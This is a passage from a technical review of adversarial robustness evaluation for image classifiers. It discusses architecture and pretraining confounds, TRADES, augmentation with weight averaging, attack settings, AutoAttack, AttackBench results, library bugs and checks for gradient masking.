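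The ranking gives good evidence that ConvNeXt suits robust fine-tuning on small datasets, but much less evidence that convolution itself is the reason. Six of the top ten configurations are versions of ConvNeXt-Base, two are hybrids and two are transformers. ConvNeXt is the only convolutional architecture in the large size class, where it appears with seven kinds of pretraining. Older CNNs did poorly. ResNet-50 with ordinary pretraining came 64th and 65th out of 80, depending on the loss, and EfficientNet-B0 came 78th and 80th.

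The finding that hybrids do best among small networks is even less reliable, because it depends partly on how EdgeNeXt is classified. The study lists EdgeNeXt as convolutional when describing its architectures but as a hybrid in its rankings. The rankings give a configuration a point for each competitor it beats in each test, up to a maximum of 2,370. Small hybrids average 1,077 points and small CNNs 645 if EdgeNeXt counts as a hybrid, but 888 and 847 if it counts as a CNN. EdgeNeXt uses attention, so the hybrid label is defensible, but reclassifying this one network nearly removes the gap. The other small hybrids include both CoaT-Tiny, the best small network, and MobileViT, which came 74th and 76th.

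#### TRADES did better as networks grew

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, TRADES ranked above standard adversarial training for 3 of the 7 small backbones, 11 of the 14 medium ones and 17 of the 19 large ones. All of the top ten configurations used TRADES. Testing the two losses only on small networks would have given no reason to prefer it.

The study's own ranking does not clearly support its finding that the two losses do equally well on transformers. TRADES ranked ahead for 15 of the 18 transformer backbones, by an average of about 210 points, compared with about 225 points for CNNs and 455 for hybrids. Hybrids seem to benefit most from TRADES, but on these figures transformers and CNNs benefit about equally.

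#### Adversarial pretraining helped when fine-tuning was short

Adversarially pretrained models led the rankings under the two protocols that use less compute, but not after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. This makes sense because the compute-intensive part of their training had already happened during pretraining.

Adversarial pretraining was the best choice under a tight training budget, but a tight budget worked poorly on these datasets. The best average was 26% after five epochs, and the top-ranked configuration with only the final layer trained averaged 30%. Both are less than half of the 66% that 50 epochs of full fine-tuning reached. The grid also can't show whether adversarial pretraining helps small networks, because it includes no adversarially pretrained small backbones.

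### Confounds and how to control them

The simplest way to control for parameter count is to compare networks within a size class, as *A Guide to Robust Generalization* did, or to hold the count nearly constant, as Peng and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues did neither across their full set of 20 networks. They said that forcing all the architectures to one size made training collapse, so they compared matched pairs as a partial substitute.

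Peng and colleagues found that three-stage networks needed far more arithmetic than four-stage networks with the same number of parameters, because they do more of their computation on high-resolution versions of the image. A grid that matches parameters should therefore report computation as well. It should also use the same final layer in every model. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the usual final layer of a ResNet-34 with one that picks the nearest class centre. Without any adversarial training, the modified network kept much more of its accuracy under a small attack.

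Published robust models often differ in training recipe as well as architecture. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares four ImageNet classifiers trained under the same threat model, at 4/255. ResNet-101 was trained on a short schedule, while ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L were trained for 300 epochs with a different optimiser and stronger augmentation. The paper discloses these differences, but no analysis of the four finished models could separate the effect of ResNet's architecture from that of its shorter training.

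Giving every network the same recipe removes that problem, but a recipe developed for CNNs may suit transformers badly, in which case the grid partly measures how well each network fits the recipe. Liu and colleagues used AutoAugment, an automatically designed mixture of image changes, on CIFAR-10, but had to drop it for their larger images because adversarially trained transformers converge badly with it there. The networks that did best in their worst-case ranking also had low clean accuracy (76% for PVTv2, against 90% for WideResNet). This may be because transformers need more data or longer training than the shared recipe gave them.

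*A Guide to Robust Generalization* tuned each configuration separately. It searched over learning rates and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with separate values for the backbone and the final layer, and over whether to lower the learning rate gradually. This is closer to what a practitioner would do, but it makes the comparison depend on how much searching each network gets.

**Equal trials or equal compute.** Suppose one trial takes 5 minutes for a small network and 90 minutes for a large one. Ten trials would take 50 minutes for the small network and 15 hours for the large one. The 2025 study instead gave each configuration 140 minutes of search, which at those speeds is enough for 28 trials of the small network but only one complete trial of the large one. Its search method stops weak trials early, which allows more trials in that time but doesn't remove the imbalance.

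Giving each configuration equal compute is the better default for practical advice, since practitioners also have fixed budgets. It favours small, fast networks, which complete more tuning trials in the same time. The large networks in the study won anyway, so that finding is fairly safe, and more tuning might have widened their lead. A narrow win for a fast network over a slow one would be less reliable. To guard against this bias, a study can report how many trials each configuration completed and check that doubling the search time for a few of them does not change the ranking.

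The study fixed β, the adjustable weight in TRADES, at 1, because standard adversarial training has no such weight and tuning it would have given TRADES an extra advantage. That is fair in one sense, but it means the grid tested TRADES at a mild setting. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 6, robust accuracy under PGD rose by 7.5 points, so the 2025 grid probably understates how robust TRADES can make a network.

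**Pretraining data.** Downloaded backbones differ in how they learned and in how much data they saw, and comparisons of pretraining methods often mix the two. The 2025 rankings make it possible to hold the architecture and loss fixed. These are six versions of ConvNeXt-Base, all fine-tuned with TRADES for 50 epochs:

| Pretraining of ConvNeXt-Base | Rank out of 80 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
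| Supervised, ImageNet-22k | 1 | 66% |
| Image–caption matching, LAION-2B | 4 | 65% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-22k then 1k | 5 | 57% |
| Adversarial, ImageNet-1k | 9 | 55% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 10 | 55% |
| Captions, then supervised fine-tuning on ImageNet-12k and 1k | 16 | 49% |

Changing only the pretraining moved the same network from first place to sixteenth. The adversarially pretrained version placed well behind the winner, but the winner was pretrained on far more data. When both used the same ImageNet-1k images, adversarial and ordinary pretraining performed about the same. More data did not always help. ViT-Base with TRADES ranked 35th when pretrained on ImageNet-1k and 52nd when pretrained on ImageNet-22k.

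A similar problem affects the study's claim that an adversarially pretrained backbone does better when fine-tuned with a different loss from the one used in pretraining. On five of the six datasets, the best configuration with such a backbone had switched losses. But all five adversarial backbones were pretrained with standard adversarial training, so switching always meant moving to TRADES, which was generally the better loss. TRADES ranked higher for 4 of these 5 backbones (80%) and for 27 of the other 35 (77%), so there is no visible extra benefit from the switch. The study reports a p-value of 0.041, but if switching and not switching were equally likely to win, switching would win on five or more of the six datasets about 11% of the time. Testing the claim properly would also require backbones pretrained with TRADES.

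### Augmentation as a factor

Data augmentation makes random changes to training images, such as flips and crops, so that the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. It reliably improves ordinary training, but *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) found that augmentation that improves classification does not always lower risk under attack.

Augmentation matters in adversarial training because of robust overfitting. Partway through training, robust accuracy on test images starts to fall while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The usual remedy is early stopping, keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out images. For several years, none of the stronger augmentations researchers tried clearly beat early stopping with the simplest recipe, a random flip and pad-and-crop (padding the border, then cropping back to the original size).

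#### Mixing methods and weight averaging

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found a missing factor. They tested Cutout, which blanks out a patch of the image, CutMix, which replaces a patch with part of another image, and MixUp, which blends two whole images. They combined these with weight averaging, which keeps a second copy of the network that follows the first one slowly:

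$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's current weights, $\theta'$ the averaged copy and $\tau$ the decay rate. With their setting of $\tau = 0.999$, the copy averages the weights over roughly the last 1,000 training steps. Training never uses the copy, so one run produces both the current and the averaged weights.

For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack and one further attack was:

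| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% |

CutMix was about a point worse than pad-and-crop without averaging, but three points better with averaging. An earlier researcher who tested CutMix without averaging could have run a careful experiment and correctly reported that it did not help.

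Rebuffi and colleagues explain the interaction by treating the averaged copy as an ensemble of snapshots from the training run. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. With CutMix, three snapshots from the same run had similar total accuracy, yet on 10,000 images each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. With pad-and-crop, later snapshots get worse through overfitting, and a long average includes these worse snapshots. The best decay rate for pad-and-crop was therefore lower, at 0.9925, which averages only about the last 130 steps.

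CutMix improved robust accuracy across network sizes, but by different amounts. On ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. On the larger WideResNet-70-16, it raised robust accuracy by 2.9 points and clean accuracy by 1.2. The robust accuracy gain was 2 points on Tiny ImageNet but only half a point on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Rebuffi and colleagues had expected the small gain on SVHN because its photographs often contain several digits, which makes CutMix a poor fit. MixUp, which blends whole images and may destroy fine detail, raised robust accuracy by less than a point on CIFAR-10.

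#### Hardness and diversity

Weight averaging is not the only way to make augmentation pay. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, got gains without it by separating two properties of an augmentation. Diversity is how many different versions of an image it can produce. Hardness is how much more vulnerable images become when it is applied, which they measure with a model $M$ that was adversarially trained on unaltered images:

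$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the test images}}{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the augmented test images}}$$

If the model scores 50% on the original images and 40% on the augmented ones, the hardness is 1.25.

More diverse augmentations generally improved both clean and robust accuracy. Harder augmentations raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy up to a point, beyond which both fell. The resulting recipe, IDBH, therefore combines varied crops, colour and shape changes, and random erasing at a moderate strength. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) later added weight averaging to training with IDBH and gained less than a point on each of its measures. Averaging had added five points to CutMix, so the smaller gain suggests that IDBH had already removed much of the overfitting.

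How hard augmentations can be before they start to hurt depends strongly on the network's capacity, so a sweep that applies one augmentation strength to every architecture will be too weak for some networks and too strong for others. *AROID* (2023) concludes that the best hardness should be set for each model and training setting, and learns an augmentation policy during training. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) mixes simple and complex augmentations in the same run, so that low-capacity networks still see many near-original images. A modest grid cannot do either for every cell, but it can include two strengths and check whether the preferred one changes with network size.

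Li and Spratling also show that a weak evaluation attack can make an augmentation look better than it is. Under AutoAttack, AutoAugment reached 48.71% robust accuracy, against 48.21% for pad-and-crop with early stopping. Earlier work had reported a large improvement because the PGD attack used in the tests overestimated AutoAugment's robustness. Early stopping that uses weak PGD to choose the best version of the network may also save a vulnerable one. A sweep that compares augmentations should recheck the saved versions with a stronger attack.

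#### What later work has confirmed

*Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) tested five newer augmentation methods at increasing probabilities of use. They improved robustness only when combined with classical changes such as flips and rotations, and made it worse when used alone. The probability of applying them also had a significant effect, contrary to earlier work. *The Power of Many* (2025) also found that single methods generally add little adversarial robustness, and it improved robustness by combining several. A "CutMix" setting in the sweep should therefore combine CutMix with flips and crops, and the probability should be recorded.

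Unbalanced data gives a similar result. RandAugment picks image changes at random from a pool. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) tested each of these changes separately on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have many more images than others. Only the contrast change improved robustness on its own. Three of the others were clearly harmful on their own but still helped as part of the pool, which fits Li and Spratling's account of diversity.

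Augmentation may also be worth including for threats other than deliberate attacks. Adversarially trained models remain weak on heavily corrupted images. To offset this, *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) proposes pairing adversarial training with AugMix, which produces training images both close to the original and far from it. An AugMix level is a sensible addition if the scenario includes bad weather or sensor faults, but otherwise it will mostly add training runs.

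None of these studies tests combinations of augmentation and pretraining on a large scale. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used the same flips, rotations and colour changes throughout, and Rebuffi and colleagues trained from scratch. A fairly small grid could test whether CutMix with averaging still gains three points on a fine-tuned ConvNeXt.

### Extra and generated training images

Extra training images are a stronger form of the same remedy. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside images, labelled by another model, to the CIFAR-10 training set, robust overfitting disappeared, and weight averaging still helped. Images from a generative model can also be used this way, and Li and Spratling report considerable improvement from adding very large amounts of unlabelled or synthetic data.

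The effect of synthetic training images is hard to isolate from published results. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no external data. The model at the top of RobustBench in April 2026, trained with 300 million synthetic images, reached 73.71%. The newer model also has a different architecture and training method, so the images can't be credited with all of the almost 14-point difference.

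Extra data may also change the value of augmentation. If CutMix helps mainly by preventing overfitting, it may add little when a large set of generated images already prevents it. A grid that compares augmentations should therefore keep the amount of extra data constant, and a grid that varies the data should include at least two augmentations. Researchers should also record what the image generator was trained on, because a generator trained on outside photographs passes information from them to the model, even if the model isn't trained on them directly.

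### Suggested levels for a modest grid

The levels below are for a researcher who fine-tunes existing backbones on one dataset. Crossing the first four factors takes 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 training runs. Hybrids are excluded because the 2025 study had no adversarially pretrained hybrid, which the second pretraining level requires.

| Factor | Suggested levels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Tiny, DeiT-Small | The 2025 study puts all three in its medium size class. Two very different CNNs prevent ConvNeXt from standing for all of them, and DeiT-Small is a transformer |
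| Pretraining | Supervised and adversarial, both on ImageNet-1k | The same images in both, so the method is the main difference |
| Loss | Standard training, adversarial training, TRADES with β = 1 and β = 6 | Standard training gives the undefended baseline, and two values of β show the trade-off |
| Augmentation | Flips with pad-and-crop, and the same plus CutMix | The usual baseline, and the mixing method with the best-documented gain |
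| Weight averaging | Off and on | CutMix's advantage over pad-and-crop reversed without it, and one run gives both versions |
| Network size | One size in the main grid, then ConvNeXt-Base for the two values of TRADES and adversarial training | The advantage of TRADES grew with size |
| Extra images | None in the main grid, then one fixed generated set for the best few cells | Extra data can hide the effect of augmentation |
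| Tuning | The same search time for every cell, with the number of completed trials reported | Equal trials would give slow networks many times more compute |

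## Choosing attacks and sweeping their parameters

A network's measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. A weak attack overstates a model's robustness, and may do so more for some models than for others, which would change their ranking. The best TRADES model from Zhang and colleagues scored 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, a bigger difference than the 3 points that CutMix gained over pad-and-crop.

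### The settings of an attack

The most important attack settings are the norm, the budget, the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. The threat model sets the norm and the budget. An attacker would choose the other four to work best against the model being attacked, so a fair test has to search for those values, just as a fair comparison of architectures has to tune each network.

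Many attacks use the same loss as most training, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. These attacks can fail badly on very confident models. Suppose a model's raw scores (logits) for three classes are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. The model gives that class a probability of 98%, and cross-entropy has a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the model's answers, so the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1 and the gradient to zero. PGD follows the sign of the gradient, which is now also zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point.

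The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this problem:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The attack succeeds when the DLR rises above zero. In the example, the DLR is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication. The DLR needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on a model that only separates normal traffic from intrusions.

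The step size and the number of steps have to suit each other. With a budget of 8 levels, twenty steps of 0.1 levels move a pixel value by at most 2 levels, so the attack tests a budget of only 2. Steps that are too large make the image jump from one edge of the budget to the other. Auto-PGD (APGD), a self-adjusting version of PGD, reduces the step size when the loss stops rising.

A restart repeats the whole attack from another random starting point and keeps any success. It helps when the first run got stuck, but it takes as much computation as that run did. Five runs of 20 steps use the same computation as one run of 100 steps.

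A fixed-budget attack such as PGD looks for the most damaging change within a given budget, while a minimum-norm attack such as Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest change that fools the model.

### Raising steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling

Carlini and colleagues warn against running even the best attacks with their default settings, because settings that researchers chose on earlier defences may work poorly on a new one. The remedy is to increase the attack's effort until more effort stops helping.

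A researcher can sweep an attack's step count and step size on a fixed sample of, say, 1,000 test images, starting with ten steps and one starting point. The researcher then keeps doubling the number of steps, trying two or three step sizes each time. Once any run fools the model on an image, that image counts as misclassified from then on, so the measured accuracy cannot rise. Without that rule, random starting points could make 80 steps look weaker than 40.

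Suppose robust accuracy is 58.0% at 10 steps, 55.1% at 20, 54.2% at 40, 54.0% at 80 and 53.9% at 160. If the researcher only needs to detect differences of half a percentage point, 80 steps is enough, because each of the last two doublings lowered accuracy by less than that. The researcher then keeps 80 steps and raises the number of restarts from 1 to 2, 5 and 10 in the same way.

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) ran 576 attacks for 1,000 steps each and found that the vast majority converged in fewer than 100. The exceptions matter because a defence may work by slowing the attack down. It is safest to repeat the convergence test on one model from each training method and run the whole grid with the largest number of steps that any of them needs.

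If accuracy levels off as the number of attack steps increases, that shows only that this attack has reached its limit. AutoAttack still lowered the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' model after extra PGD steps had stopped doing so.

### AutoAttack and scoring input by input

AutoAttack bundles four attacks that fail in different ways:

| Part | How it works | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | APGD with the cross-entropy loss | A strong general-purpose attack |
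| APGD-DLR | APGD with the DLR loss | Still works when a model's scores are very large |
| FAB | Steps towards the estimated boundary between classes, then back towards the original image | Looks for the smallest change, so it doesn't depend on one budget |
| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's output scores | Needs no gradients |

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in 2020, lets users tune only the number of iterations, so results from different laboratories are comparable. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with it. According to *Auto-ART*, a 2026 paper that presents an automated testing tool, they measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. However, AutoAttack's set of attacks is fixed, and Sheatsley and colleagues note that it may fail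 on a defence that an expert could break with an attack designed for that defence.

An ensemble needs scoring input by input. Suppose ten inputs, all classified correctly without an attack. Attack 1 beats inputs 1 to 5 and attack 2 beats inputs 4 to 8:

| | Inputs 1–3 | Inputs 4–5 | Inputs 6–8 | Inputs 9–10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | Fooled | Fooled | Correct | Correct | 50% |
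| Attack 2 | Correct | Fooled | Fooled | Correct | 50% |
| Either attack | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled | Correct | 20% |

As with several types of change, an input counts as robust only if it survives every attack. Only inputs 9 and 10 do, so robustness is 20%. Both scores are 50%, so reporting their average or the lower one would overstate robustness by 30 points.

Running attack 2 only on the five inputs that survived attack 1 would give the same 20% with less computation, but it wouldn't show how attack 2 does by itself. A sweep that treats the attack as a factor needs to run every attack on every input, at least in some cells.

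### Security evaluation curves

All of these figures describe one budget. A security evaluation curve shows robust accuracy at every budget. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, define it as

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} I\left(d^*_x > \varepsilon\right)$$

Here $D$ is the test set, $d^*_x$ is the size of the smallest change the attack found that fools the model on input $x$, and $I$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An input that the model already gets wrong has $d^*_x = 0$, so $\rho(0)$ is the clean accuracy.

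Suppose an attack fools a model on four images with changes of 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels. Accuracy is 100% for budgets below 2, then 75% up to 4, 50% up to 6, 25% up to 8, and 0% from 8 up. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve, while a fixed-budget attack has to run again at each budget.

The area under the curve summarises it in one number:

$$\text{AUSEC}(\varepsilon_0) = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

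A smaller area means a stronger attack or a weaker model. In the example, the area is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 5 levels, which is also the average of the smallest changes, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The area always equals this average if the curve reaches zero before $\varepsilon_0$. Carlini and colleagues list the average smallest change as one of the common definitions of robustness, so the area is another form of a familiar measure. A few images that are very hard to attack can dominate the average, but capping the range at a sensible $\varepsilon_0$ limits their effect.

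Plotting accuracy against budget helps most when two models' curves cross. A model with 55% accuracy at a budget of 8 levels and 10% at 12 would outrank one with 50% and 35% on any leaderboard that tests only at 8. Cinà and colleagues warn that testing at one budget may encourage attacks and defences that work well only at that budget. A sweep can guard against this with little extra compute by reporting accuracy at several budgets, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels.

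### What AttackBench found about attacks and their code

Papers that propose an attack usually compare it with older ones on their own choice of models, data and number of steps. AttackBench reruns the attacks under one protocol. Cinà and colleagues collected 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six libraries and from the original code, and tested them on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four ImageNet classifiers, most of them defended. Each configuration is one implementation on one model. The paper gives a total of 815 configurations, but the runs it lists add up to 650, with all 102 implementations on each of the five CIFAR-10 models and 35 on each of the four ImageNet models. The attacks run almost entirely with their default settings, so tuning them might change the ranking.

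#### The query budget and the optimality score

Every attack gets at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, which allows 1,000 steps for an attack that makes one prediction and computes one gradient per step. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. After the limit, it returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack keeps running but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the best altered image the attack finds.

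Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search to find the smallest change that works. For ℓ∞ attacks, AttackBench starts at a budget of one level and doubles it until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halves the range. If the smallest budget that works is 5.3 levels, the search tries 1, 2, 4 and 8, then 6, 5 and so on. The search makes ten tries, which leaves about 100 attack steps for each.

The score compares each attack with an ideal attack $a^*$ that uses, for every image, the smallest change that any attack in the benchmark found:

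$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{AUSEC}_{a}(\varepsilon_0)}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{AUSEC}_{a^*}(\varepsilon_0)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the clean accuracy, so $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area under the curve for an attack that never succeeds. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the ideal on every image scores 1.

For the same four images, clean accuracy is 100% and $\varepsilon_0$ = 10. Attack A needs changes of 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels, attack B needs 4, 2, 6 and 10, and the ideal attack needs 2, 2, 6 and 8. The areas are 5, 5.5 and 4.5, so A scores (10 − 5)/(10 − 4.5), or 91%, and B scores 82%. A scores below 100% because B needed a smaller change on the second image. The score also depends on which attacks are in the pool, and adding a strong one lowers the scores of the others.

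Averaged over the models for each dataset, the best attacks were:

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. All the top attacks shrink their step size as they run. Members of the AttackBench team also developed σ-zero, DDN and AdvLib, one of the best-performing libraries. This is a possible conflict of interest, though the public protocol makes favouritism easy to check.

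No attack reached 100%, which supports using ensembles, and the results for individual models are stronger evidence. AdvLib's version of FAB scored 98.4% on one defended CIFAR-10 model and 0.6% on another, whose activation function disrupts gradients. APGD from the same library scored 97.6% and 95.8% on the same two models. Testing both models only with FAB would have made the second look far more robust.

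#### Differences between versions of the same attack

On one robust CIFAR-10 model, five libraries' versions of the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack scored 95.5%, 94.4%, 94.4%, 84.4% and 68.8%. The lowest score came from the widely used Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose version computes two gradients when one would be enough, so it takes fewer steps with the same number of passes.

The APGD results show two other causes acting together, a default setting and a limit on passes. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. By default, ART runs the attack from five starting points and the original from one, so ART's version used up its passes before it could try small budgets. With a fixed budget and no limit on passes, five starts would normally make the attack stronger.

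On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% and AdvLib's version scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original uses cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib uses DLR. They report a similar gap under ℓ2, but their results table groups the two ℓ2 versions as performing alike, so the ℓ∞ comparison is safer to rely on.

They also list five programming errors:

- The original code of the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes when its starting images do not already fool the model.
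- In the TorchAttacks library, DeepFool crashes on a batch that contains a label equal to the number of classes.
- TorchAttacks' FAB crashes under ℓ1 because the code has no case for that norm.
- ART's JSMA attack has no untargeted version.
- Foolbox's FMN attack crashes under ℓ0 when it projects the image back into the permitted range.

The fourth is more a missing feature than an error. All five are easy to notice, whereas a silent failure can end up in a published table. For example, some libraries return the last altered image instead of the best one, which makes the attack look weaker than it is. AttackBench's wrapper corrects this, so someone who runs the same library directly may get weaker attacks than the benchmark's scores suggest.

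AttackBench's detailed results include a silent failure. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 model, TorchAttacks' ℓ2 version of APGD made one prediction, computed no gradients and was recorded as succeeding on 5.2% of images. The model gets the same percentage wrong without any attack, so the attack did nothing. By the formula it should score zero, but its score in the table is 66.2%.

A sweep should record the library, its version and every default setting. Running a few cells with a second implementation takes little compute and can catch problems in the first.

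### Taking attacks apart and recombining them

AttackBench tests attacks that already exist. Sheatsley and colleagues asked whether the existing ones are the best available, and built new ones by mixing their parts. They split attacks into six components:

| Component | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner, DLR, or none |
| Saliency map (a rule for weighting which inputs to change) | JSMA's, DeepFool's, or none |
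| Norm that shapes each step | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| Random starting point | On, off |
| Change of variables (rewriting the input so that it can't leave its valid range) | On, off |
| Optimiser | Plain gradient descent, Adam, momentum as in APGD, FAB's backward step |

The combinations make 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. Sheatsley and colleagues tested them against ordinary and adversarially trained models on seven datasets, four of which were tables of data about network traffic, malware or phishing sites.

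Many new combinations beat the known attacks. On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues measured the budget that each attack needed to push accuracy below 1%. The best new attack needed 41% less than JSMA under ℓ0, 50% less than Carlini–Wagner under ℓ2, and 8% less than APGD-DLR under ℓ∞. The small gain under ℓ∞ suggests that researchers have already explored that norm thoroughly. PGD ranked 49th of the 192 ℓ∞ attacks by this measure, but it needed only about 30% more budget than the best one. DeepFool and FAB cut accuracy sharply with tiny changes but never got it below 1%, so they counted as failures. Sheatsley and colleagues take this as a reason to judge attacks on the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

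They therefore ranked attacks by how closely each follows the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which uses whichever attack leaves the lowest accuracy at each budget. This is a weaker standard than the ideal attack in AttackBench, because it picks one attack for the whole test set. In the example with ten inputs, it would leave 50% accuracy, while choosing the best attack for each input would leave 20%.

Attack rankings changed a great deal with the conditions. The ten best attacks on an ordinary MNIST model under ℓ2 had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. Rankings on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to any other dataset. Under ℓ∞, rankings carried over almost perfectly between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and between the two network-intrusion datasets.

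Attacks did worse with a change of variables in all 86 statistically significant comparisons. Random starts helped in 51 of 83 comparisons, but they were a poor choice for ℓ0 attacks because the random change used up most of the perturbation budget.

It is less clear which loss is best. Cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of comparisons on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, 45 percentage points more than on ordinary models. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest this is because those models had also trained on cross-entropy. In AttackBench, APGD did far better with DLR on ImageNet, where three of the four models were adversarially trained. The two studies use different datasets, models and code, so they don't directly contradict each other, but together they are a good reason to run both losses in every cell.

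AutoAttack plus a tuned PGD is a reasonable starting point for most image sweeps. Sweeps on tabular data or under an unusual norm have less earlier work to draw on, so a pilot with several different attacks is worth running.

### Checks that reveal a failed attack

An attack that fails because of a bug or useless gradients produces the same high robust accuracy as an attack that fails because the model is robust. Gradient masking is the usual name for defences that hide or distort the gradients without making the model any harder to fool. Several relationships must hold if the attack is working:

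| What should happen | Why |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls as the budget grows, and ends at or below chance | With a budget of 128 levels, the attacker can turn every image plain grey. The model must then give the same answer every time, which is right for 10% of images on CIFAR-10 |
| White-box attacks do at least as well as black-box attacks | The white-box attacker can do everything that the black-box attacker can |
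| Attacks with many steps do at least as well as single-step attacks | The single step is one of the options available to a multi-step attack |
| More steps or restarts never raise accuracy | The earlier successes are still available |
| Random changes within the budget find nothing that the attack missed | An attack that uses gradients should beat guessing |

Mądry and colleagues' experiment varying the attacker's knowledge passes the second check because accuracy was lowest when the attack had access to the model itself. If an attack built on a copy of the model had lowered accuracy further, the white-box attack would have been flawed.

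The first check would have caught some of the weak implementations in AttackBench. ART's Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the robust CIFAR-10 model on only 61.2% of images even with no limit on the size of the change, which means it wasn't working properly. AdvLib's version of the same attack fooled the model on 99.9%.

These checks catch broken attacks more reliably than mediocre ones, such as the long PGD runs on the TRADES model.

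#### When TRADES hides its gradients

Training settings can also inflate measured robustness. *Auto-ART* cites Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), who found that TRADES produces models with masked gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight β. Adversarial training rewards the network for resisting the attack used during training. The network can do that by moving the class boundaries away from the images or by making its gradients useless to the attack. Masking gradients this way raises accuracy under PGD but gives little protection against other attacks.

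Any grid that varies β can run into this problem, because β is one of the settings that can cause it. Recording the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy in every cell helps detect it. The gap was 3.5 points for Zhang and colleagues' model. If most cells in a sweep show a gap of three or four points and one shows twelve, that cell probably has masked gradients, which would make its PGD score misleading. Li, Liang and colleagues also suggest adding Gaussian noise to the training images to remedy the problem.

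### What Auto-ART automates

Auto-ART, released in April 2026, tries to combine much of this in one pipeline, with more than 50 attacks and 28 defence modules. Before running any attacks, it checks a model for signs of masked gradients and estimates the model's robustness. It then attacks the model under several norms, reports the average and worst results, and produces a pass or fail verdict with a report for auditors. It also uses a memory of earlier results to help choose which attacks to run.

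The most useful feature of *Auto-ART* is its worst-case reporting, because few published results include it. *Auto-ART* reports an average drop of 23.5 points from a model's ℓ∞ accuracy to its accuracy under the norm where it is weakest. The abstract calls this the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the experiments put that gap at 11.2 points. The true drop may be larger than 23.5 points, because the pipeline uses only one ℓ1 attack, EAD, and even the best version of EAD scored only 70% on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench.

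The screening is less convincing. The Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI) compares the distance between classes in the network's last hidden layer with the spread within each class:

$$\text{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{inter}} - d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}}$$

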